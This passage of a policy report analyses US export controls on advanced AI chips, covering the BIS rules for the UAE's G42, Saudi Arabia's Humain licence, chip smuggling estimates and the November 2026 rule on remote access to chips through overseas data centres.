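The American companies' approval extends to their subsidiaries. For G42, however, BIS named the parent, one cloud subsidiary and Core42, so a new G42 subsidiary could not assume it was covered.

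The exemption for government agencies could also matter for frontier training. The Technology Innovation Institute, which built Falcon, belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government. BIS excluded state-owned companies and grantees from the exemption but did not explain how to classify such an institute.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI, received a weaker benefit than G42. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that this sentence appears only in the explanatory preamble and authorises nothing by itself. Steptoe, another law firm, adds that MGX is not an approved entity, so exporters must still apply for each licence.

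The most important change for G42 was that BIS set no quantity limit in the July rule, whereas its 2025 approval had been capped at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. BIS also published no security conditions in the rule. Any that bind G42 are in unpublished agreements between the companies and governments, although the general bans on military uses and blacklisted customers still apply. BIS also gave up the chance to review each G42 shipment before export.

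BIS also made it fairly quick to approve more companies. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The secretary does not have to consult the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences.

BIS justified all this mainly by citing the UAE's military cooperation and its investment in the United States, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that it keeps an enforcement officer in the country to work with local authorities against smuggling. Only the export controls and the officer bear on whether the chips will be diverted.

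Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as the template if Washington upgrades other countries. On 14 July, the day BIS published the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule as such.

### The April 2027 deadline

The Federal Register gives 6 April as the deadline for G42 and Core42 to become "U.S. companies", in both the preamble and the binding text, and the law firm Steptoe reports the same date. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note by Egan, Leiter and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, gives 10 April. The dates may differ because 6 April is 270 days after the rule took effect, while 10 April is 270 days after BIS published it.

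More importantly, the condition of becoming American appears only in the preamble, not in the binding text. Under the binding note, both approvals expire automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a literal reading, G42 could move its headquarters to Texas in March and still lose its approval in April if BIS did nothing. BIS would presumably act in that case, but the decision would be up to the bureau.

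BIS did not define "U.S. companies," so no one outside the government seems to know what it means here. American export control experts said they had never seen such a clause and were unsure whether to take it seriously, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

By early November 2026, the only known progress was exploratory talks. Bloomberg had reported in September that G42 was discussing the sale of a majority stake to an American company, but had named no candidate. G42 said only that it already had American shareholders, partners and subsidiaries, and that it continually assessed its options. Core42 had raised $550 million to enlarge a data centre in New York and had leased space in Minneapolis. These projects give the company more American assets but don't change who owns it.

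Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. It has commercial reasons to do so. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising them computing power that stays under their own legal and political control. But American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that an American company holds anywhere. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of this product. For the UAE's leaders, selling control would also mean giving up the company through which they hoped to become an important AI power.

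Washington may not want to enforce the deadline strictly. A temporary approval lets it reopen negotiations in 2027, over Chinese ties or over the $1.4 trillion. It may also want a stake in the company, like those the administration has taken in Intel and other businesses. The UAE has some bargaining power too. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake are investors in G42, and Emirati funds are important backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

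### Objections and replies

Some critics thought the July rule would weaken security because G42 no longer needed a licence for each shipment. Al Kaissi replied that this "makes no sense", because Core42 would keep the regulated environment it had designed with the American government and Microsoft. That promise is believable for now, since the system already works and costs little to keep, and the company would be badly hurt by losing its approval in April. It will be less believable once G42 has a large stock of chips and a permanent approval.

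The more damaging objection concerns the president's family, which is linked to the cryptocurrency business World Liberty Financial. The company issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that can be exchanged for a dollar. MGX used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC report. A stablecoin's issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest, so at 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year until the holders redeemed their tokens.

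Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, also bought 49 per cent of World Liberty itself for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, backed the purchase and that the parties signed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. If so, he was in business with the president's family before the two governments agreed the May framework. The White House and World Liberty have denied any connection between the purchase and decisions about chips.

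When the July rule came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned it and called for Lutnick to testify. Democratic lawmakers said before the November elections that they would investigate the chip approvals if they won Congress. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, did not expect even that to reverse American policy, because American cloud companies and the Gulf had become too dependent on each other.

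The public record does not prove that the payments bought the chips, and some of it suggests they did not. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025, so the Emirati stake cannot have been necessary for an approval of that size. That comparison does not apply to the July 2026 terms, which Saudi Arabia did not receive. BIS gave reasons for trusting the UAE as a country, and some of them also apply to G42, whose approval followed two and a half years of negotiation over its Chinese ties. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX, which had paid with the Trump family's stablecoin.

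## Saudi Arabia and Humain: a similar bargain on different terms

Saudi Arabia launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, the same month President Trump and the UAE agreed their framework. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), backed the company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to the digital infrastructure publication Capacity. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the technology arm of Aramco, the state oil company. In November 2026 Aramco bought 49 per cent of Humain for about $2.6 billion and PIF kept the rest, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026).

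American officials who deal with Humain are dealing with the Saudi state, much as they deal with the Emirati state through G42. But G42 had been working with Chinese companies for years when Washington began to press it, whereas Humain was new and had few such ties to give up.

Humain plans to run data centres, sell cloud computing and develop AI models, including Arabic ones. It wants 3 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives a figure of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, so Humain would need about 1.5 million chips.

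### The November 2025 partnership and licence

Saudi Arabia offered investment early, promising to put $600 billion into the United States during President Trump's visit in May 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit. In Washington that November, the crown prince raised the promise to almost $1 trillion, roughly a year of Saudi economic output. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the November agreements gives no deadline for the investment.

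The same fact sheet covers an AI memorandum, future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, nearly 300 tanks, and cooperation on nuclear energy and minerals. Because the package includes so much, outsiders cannot tell what Saudi Arabia gave in return for access to chips specifically.

The next day the two countries' foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which covers "the supply of advanced semiconductors", according to the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) describes a plan to use Saudi land, energy and location to serve customers at home and abroad.

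The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, the same allowance as G42's. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS would monitor compliance but was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may have been unsettled when the department announced the approval.

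The department did not publish the requirements. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the agreements said the wider deals with both countries included terms against passing technology to adversaries, but would not describe the licence conditions. Two months later the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the conditions and to say how long delivery would take after approval, because chips lose value quickly when a new generation comes out.

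G42 spent two years cutting Chinese ties before it got its allowance of 35,000 chips, while Humain got the same allowance six months after its launch. Washington may not have wanted to favour one Gulf partner over the other. It may also have thought the number small enough to risk on an untested company.

### Licensed chips, orders and ambitions

Humain's announcements include both chips it may buy and chips it hopes to buy. In May 2025 Humain and Nvidia announced up to 500 megawatts (MW) of data centres over five years, which would need several hundred thousand chips (TelecomTV, *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, 2026). The first batch was to be 18,000 chips (Fortune, 2025). By August Saudi regulators had approved that purchase but the US government had not (Capacity, *How Humain plans to use US chips*, 2025).

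The position in November 2026 was roughly this:

| Status | Project | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed by BIS | Humain's allowance from November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about 70 MW |
| Running | Nvidia B300 and AMD MI355X systems in Saudi Arabia | Number of chips not published |
| Nvidia expansion announced in October 2026 | B300s, from late 2026 | About 6,000 chips, 14 MW |
| Nvidia expansion announced in October 2026 | Vera Rubin chips, from mid-2027 | About 21,000 chips, 70 MW |
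| Preliminary agreement | Space for Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam | Up to 50 MW from late 2027 |
| Ambition | Data centre with Elon Musk's xAI | 500 MW |
| Ambition | Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 |
| Ambition | Computing cluster with Luma AI, an American video company | 2 GW |

EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) gives the details of the Nvidia expansion and the Nebius agreement. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the AMD systems are serving customers and gives the joint venture's target. The American Bazaar and Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* describe the xAI and Luma plans.

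The licensed chips would fill about a fortieth of the 3 GW that Humain wants by 2030. Even the October expansion probably exceeds the licence. Vera Rubin is Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. If each Vera Rubin chip counted as only two GB300s, 21,000 of them would count as 42,000, above the 35,000 allowed. Humain will need another approval unless BIS has already granted one privately.

Humain has also committed much of this computing power to other companies. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer. According to EnterpriseAM, those 50 MW are part of the Vera Rubin order, which would leave about 6,000 Rubin chips for everyone else. Other American customers include Luma and the software company Adobe, which is moving some of its work to Humain's Qualcomm chips.

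These commitments follow from how Humain raises money. It wants to sign customers first, then use their contracts to attract loans and outside investors. A separate fund would pay for chips. If lenders depend on the rent from a cluster, Humain cannot easily take it back from tenants for its own six-month training run. This may limit Saudi Arabia's own training more than anything the US government has published, although a state willing to repay the lenders could still do it. Not all the money is commercial. In November 2026 a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend up to $293 million towards about 25 MW of chips, as part of the package in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

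American companies also have their own projects in Saudi Arabia. Amazon's cloud business planned to open its Saudi operation in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026). Humain also has a long-term agreement with Microsoft, and one with Mistral, the French developer, to build AI under Saudi control.

### A promise about Huawei

In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for its licence, Amin gave American officials detailed guarantees, including that the company would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, have also insisted that Chinese companies will not use their data centres, according to Techreport.

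The rest of the kingdom made no such promise. The government's data and AI authority signed agreements with Alibaba and Huawei years before Humain existed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei on AI*. Huawei opened a cloud data centre in Riyadh in September 2023, and Deng's *Huawei’s cloud unit opens new data centre in Riyadh* described it as the company's first public cloud service in the Middle East. Saudi telephone networks, like Emirati ones, also rely on Huawei, according to an analyst in Axios' *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* (2025).

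Saudi universities also work with Chinese researchers. In 2023 King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus released AceGPT, an Arabic model adapted from Meta's Llama 2. The Financial Times reported that year that some people at the Saudi university feared it would lose access to American chips because of such ties.

Aramco is a harder case now that it owns nearly half of Humain. Techreport says Aramco offered its data centres to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in February 2025, but South Asia Monitor's *Riyadh’s High-Stakes Power Game* says only that Aramco uses DeepSeek at one of its data centres. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so Aramco can run a model on its own servers without giving DeepSeek any access to them, whereas renting DeepSeek the servers would give it computing power.

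More Chinese companies arrived in 2026. BytePlus, ByteDance's business cloud arm, agreed with the Saudi telecoms company Mobily to build a physical cloud site in Riyadh, its first in the Middle East, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Tencent's cloud business obtained a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients. The headquarters test should keep both from installing advanced American chips there without a licence, but it doesn't stop them from competing for the customers that Humain and its American partners want.

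### A Saudi model built in China

In September 2026 Humain launched HUMAIN-M3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency. MiniMax started from its own M3 family and trained the model further on more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of Arabic text. Xinhua says HUMAIN-M3 had the highest average score among the leading models tested on seven Arabic benchmarks, but does not name the organisation that ran the tests.

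A rough calculation shows how little computing power this took. Training usually needs about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token. HUMAIN-M3 has 428 billion parameters, so for a trillion tokens:

6 × 428 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That estimate is about a fifteenth of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It is probably too high, because M3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete the training run in about eleven weeks, and Humain's full allowance could complete it in about a day.

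Humain therefore probably went to MiniMax because it lacked a strong model to start from, or engineers who had trained one, rather than because it was short of chips. Its earlier Arabic model, ALLaM 34B, originated in the government's data authority and was less than a tenth the size of HUMAIN-M3. The new model gives the kingdom a useful product but does not make it a frontier AI developer, because MiniMax did the training and gained most of the experience.

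Commissioning the model does not break Amin's promise, which was about Huawei equipment. It comes closer to what BIS warned companies about in May 2025, which was letting American chips train Chinese models. It is not obvious whether HUMAIN-M3 counts as Chinese, and Xinhua does not say whose chips MiniMax used. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) took the project as a sign that the kingdom was deepening AI ties with China while pursuing large American partnerships.

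BIS said it would monitor Humain's licence conditions, but they are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include a ban on Huawei. Inspectors would find it harder to spot a Chinese customer behind an intermediary than Huawei equipment in a rack, though since November 2026 BIS has expected exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review. Humain's strongest incentive to comply is that it needs BIS's approval for nearly everything it still wants to build.

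### Why Riyadh has narrower access than Abu Dhabi

BIS's July 2026 rule moved the UAE into the most trusted country group and did not mention Saudi Arabia. Exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia still need a licence. June Park told EnterpriseAM that Humain's access "may be ephemeral", because Washington can revoke a licence for a particular product or user.

Park suggested several reasons for the difference. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status only it and India hold, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, which is more common. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but it is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Congress has raised concerns about both countries' ties to China, so those ties do not clearly distinguish them.

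Timing may matter as well, though Park gave it little weight. The UAE waited 14 months between its framework and the July rule. If Saudi Arabia waited as long after the November 2025 memorandum, its rule would come in January 2027. The Emirati terms would not suit Humain well, however. Humain is state-owned, so the exemption for government agencies would not cover it, and BIS would have to approve it by name. If BIS also asked Humain to become an American company, as it has asked G42, PIF or Aramco would presumably have to sell control. Aramco's purchase in November left the company state-owned.

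Washington has kept more control over Saudi Arabia's future supply, while the UAE has made the larger concessions and received the larger benefits:

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42; no cap on G42 in the July 2026 rule | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s licensed for Humain; no national figure published |
| Who operates the chips | Mostly American companies, with G42 running its own share | Mainly Humain and its joint ventures, often for American customers |
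| Who owns the chips | American companies and G42, reportedly four to one | Humain and its joint ventures, possibly investment funds later |
| Chinese ties given up | G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and would phase out Huawei hardware | Humain promised not to buy from Huawei; no known divestment |
| Investment pledged in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Almost $1 trillion |
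| Legal status, November 2026 | Country Group A:5; G42 and Core42 need no licence until 6 April 2027 | Licence required; Washington can revoke Humain's |

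## Checking chips after delivery: diversion, rented access and the November 2026 rule

BIS decided who could receive chips when it approved G42 and Humain, but it has much less control over what buyers do with them after delivery. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and the chips inside are worth nearly $190,000 at the price implied by Anthropic's estimate. An owner in Malaysia could ship the server to China, or keep it and rent it over the internet to a company in Shenzhen. BIS did not clearly restrict such renting until November 2026.

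### Estimates and cases of diversion

Smuggled sales go unreported, so every total is partly a guess. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They put the number of AI chips that reached China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports about smuggling networks and on sellers' claims.

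The median estimate is nearly three times the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country over three years. The range is so wide, from a minor problem to a serious gap in the controls, that the estimate can't show whether enforcement is improving.

In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. At $23,500 each, that would be about 42,000 H100s, or 170,000 a year at that rate. The real number of chips was probably lower, because the sales included newer and more expensive models. The annual figure is close to the CNAS median, but both depend partly on sellers' claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

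Court cases provide firmer evidence, but about much smaller quantities. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, they bought the chips through a company registered as a property business that had never handled a property deal. Two shipments totaling 400 A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100s by TPP, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, of H100s and H200s.

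In March 2026, prosecutors in New York alleged diversion on a far larger scale. They charged three people connected to Super Micro, an American server maker, but not the company itself, over servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the buyer bought about $2.5 billion worth and that a large part went on to China. If the allegations are true, one network moved more than the Financial Times had found in the whole market over three months.

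American officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The company denies sending chips to China.

Until November 2026, a Malaysian company could buy H100s without a licence, so BIS had no application on file naming the buyer or the intended use. A smuggler who used such a company as a front broke American law only when the chips were sent on to China.

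### What each kind of check can find

BIS's most direct check is a visit by one of its export control officers, who are posted abroad and inspect buyers' premises to see whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Comparing the serial numbers in a data centre with the exporter's records should reveal missing chips. But the New York prosecutors alleged that the defendants set out dummy servers to fool auditors, so an officer has to see the machines running to be sure. Even then, a visit reveals little about who is using them from another country.

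An audit can trace rentals through contracts, payments and usage records, but it works less well if the named customer is a front for somebody else or the operator does not have the records. Colocation operators, for example, provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers. They "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users", Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

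Operators check customers before or during a rental by asking who owns and controls them and what they will do with the chips. These checks can identify a subsidiary that openly names its Chinese parent. A shell company with a local director and a false account of its purpose is much harder to spot, and the operator loses revenue if closer checks lead it to reject the customer.

American authorities have also reportedly hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to The Tech Portal. A tracker can lead investigators to a smuggler's warehouse, but only until somebody finds it. Trackers also can't help investigators find chips that left the factory without one.

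Location verification would work by timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within about 800 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China.

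A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network could also cause it. A chip that never replies may be in China, switched off or on an isolated network. The method also works only if nobody has extracted the secret key and put it in another machine nearby. It does not detect remote access, because a chip in Johor passes the test no matter who rents it.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its customers. It may help honest operators track their equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking and remote shut-off mechanisms, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It also has a commercial reason to object, because Chinese regulators questioned the company in July 2025 about possible hidden controls in the H20.

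Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location verification for exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The law firms' accounts of the November 2026 rule mention no such requirement.

Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over rented access to chips. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule, according to WilmerHale. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

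### A licence to serve Chinese customers

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the data centre will give a large amount of computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, as the headquarters test defines them. The limit is 12 million TPP:

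12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is roughly 330 B200 chips. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much without a licence.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. Suppose it rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore to the same Chinese company. Each site provides 6.32 million TPP, about half the limit. If the two sites pool their resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system, BIS treats them as linked data centres and adds their TPP together. The total is 12.64 million, so the operator needs a licence. If the sites run separately, each stays below the limit.

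In a year at 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese company could also rent about 7,500 H100s in total by staying just under the limit with each of ten unconnected operators. Using them as one cluster would risk making them linked sites, but the company could use them separately to run finished models for customers, generate training data or test many small models at once.

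The law firms also describe the count differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group, while WilmerHale says BIS counts the access covered companies receive at a site. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would be under the limit on Katten's reading but might be over it on WilmerHale's.

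### Who has to ask, and how much they must know

The rule applies to data-centre operators as well as exporters. If an operator bought chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. WilmerHale found no exemption for American operators, so an American cloud company would also need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt to ByteDance.

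Intermediaries can also trigger the requirement. A Singaporean customer that owns its business outright does so if it uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight notes that BIS's explanation also covers a customer that provides models to a Chinese company. Read literally, that explanation would require an operator to ask about its customers' customers.

Exporters have to collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, so exporters no longer benefit from not asking. Nvidia and the companies that build servers from its chips can also refuse to supply an operator that keeps poor records, which would hurt the operator long before an American court could act against it.

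BIS promised to decide applications case by case. Legal 500 read this as openness to granting licences but found no explanation of what BIS would weigh. BIS still presumes denial if the same Chinese company applies to buy B200s outright. Treating rentals more leniently makes some sense, because a provider can cut off access to rented chips but a seller has no control over chips it has exported.

BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, because it did not see the same security threat. An online shop could rent 5,000 H100s to choose which products to show, as long as the supplier reported the arrangement. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so the shop could not use the chips to write product descriptions. Katten also found that the rule contradicts the explanation published with it, which allows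 existing providers to serve recommender systems for only 90 days without a licence.

The 90-day limit also covers every data centre that was already above the threshold with Chinese customers. Counting from publication, the deadline is 17 February 2027. An operator that continues operating without a licence after that may "face future export restrictions". The rule does not settle what happens if an operator applies in December and BIS has not answered by the deadline, which Legal 500 listed as an open question.

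In BIS's view, some earlier arrangements may already have been illegal. It wrote that its existing headquarters test had always covered a data centre where a Chinese company was the purchaser, directly or indirectly, or used more than half the computing power remotely. It urged companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity was not an export. Companies that relied on that advice now have to choose between reporting a violation they may not have committed and risking enforcement.

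### Five more countries, and the UAE

BIS also began requiring a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the end user's customers are. The final rule left out Norway and South Africa, which earlier press reports had also named. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

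BIS will judge these applications case by case too. According to National Law Review, it will consider American security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on what the Malaysian government does, which gives that government a reason to help BIS.

Companies with an American headquarters or parent need no licence in the five countries, but their suppliers must report each month's shipments by the first business day of the following month. The reports list the buyer, its ultimate parent, any other end users, the product and the quantity. If suppliers file them properly, BIS will know more about chips going to Microsoft in Johor than about chips going to a local company in Warsaw, whose purchases require neither a licence nor a report.

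For the UAE, the rule kept the July arrangement and added a presumption of approval for companies that still need licences. But the new limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to the approved Emirati companies. G42 can import chips without a licence for its own use, but it would need one to rent 1,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai.

The position for a large order of H100s is now:

| Recipient | Licence for the shipment |
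|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No |
| American company in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, case by case |
| G42 in the UAE, with only approved end users | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Other private company in the UAE, not approved | Yes, presumption of approval |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Any of these, if it will rent over 12 million TPP to a Chinese company | Yes, case by case |

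The rule also tightens control over chip manufacturing. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC needs a licence to transfer the most powerful data-centre chips if their designer lacks BIS's approval or authorisation. BIS wanted oversight of companies in certain countries that design their own chips and have them made elsewhere. The requirement would affect a Saudi or Malaysian firm that tried to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some Israeli designers, because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose firms can qualify as authorised.

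### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The same document formally rescinded the January 2025 rule, eighteen months after BIS announced it would not enforce it. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the three tiers, the control on model weights, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the special status for approved data centres. It kept the exception for chips sent abroad for manufacturing, an older, more general programme for validated end users, and worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made with American technology.

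The country quotas ended with the tiers. They were the only figures a government could use to judge how many chips its companies could expect, and BIS did not replace them with anything comparable. The only new number is the 12 million TPP limit, which depends on who rents the chips, so an Indian company can buy as many H100s as it can afford for its own training runs. The November rule is aimed at Chinese access. BIS (2026) said the rule's purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and did not mention keeping those countries behind the frontier.

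BIS did warn that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions go well beyond withholding chips, since they could hurt exporters in unrelated industries such as furniture or palm oil.

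### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Two days after the rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators that they should comply, and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and could not "simply accuse" anyone, though his government was investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

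Other ministers responded differently. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and expected the two governments to find common ground, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. A week later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). American firms need no licence in Malaysia, so he accepted the part of the rule that burdens the country least.

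The damage to Malaysia's economy may be modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres lose six months of operation and developers postpone a quarter of ongoing construction. Malaysia expected growth of 4.8 to 5.3 per cent in 2026. The estimate covers the whole economy, but the losses would fall mostly on projects that depend on Chinese tenants. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks of Malaysian data centres.

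Chinese AI companies had anticipated the rule. Four days before its release, Reuters reported that they were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres, according to The Tech Portal. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.

### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS has few people to do these checks. In 2025 it reportedly had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Inspecting only Malaysia's 117 approved projects, one a week, would take that officer more than two years. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for 2024 to police exports of every kind. Over two years, Megaspeed alone spent more than twelve times as much on Nvidia chips as BIS would have received at that rate.

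The rule partly compensates for this by making suppliers do the checking. There are few chipmakers and large server makers, and they have assets in the United States, so BIS can punish them without sending staff abroad. A large exporter would probably rather lose a suspicious customer than its right to export. But the checks depend on the quality of the customer's answers, and an exporter is no better than BIS at detecting a well-made front company.

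Licensing will add to the workload, since applications from the five countries will arrive alongside those from operators trying to meet the February deadline. BIS also has to apply a rule that it did not write. Its announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

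The legal basis is also uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over goods, software and technology that cross borders or change hands. WilmerHale doubts that the act clearly covers a foreign company selling computing time on chips it already owns. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power. Companies may struggle to test this in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from ordinary judicial review. A foreign operator with no American business can refuse to apply, and BIS's main remedy is then to stop the operator's next delivery.

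Host governments could supply much of the missing information, but Malaysia does not have it yet. Johari said in late November that his ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. He has promised a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of controlled chips they import, and the government expects to introduce a bill in 2027. The American deadline is in February, so BIS will probably have to judge the first Malaysian applications based on little more than what operators say about their customers.

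## Judging whether limits on chips prevent frontier entry

Even if BIS could find every diverted chip, a country might still train a frontier model with the chips it was allowed to buy. BIS described the AI Diffusion Rule's country quota, about 50,000 H100s, as enough for any model short of the frontier, a claim that a short calculation can test.

### What 50,000 H100s could train

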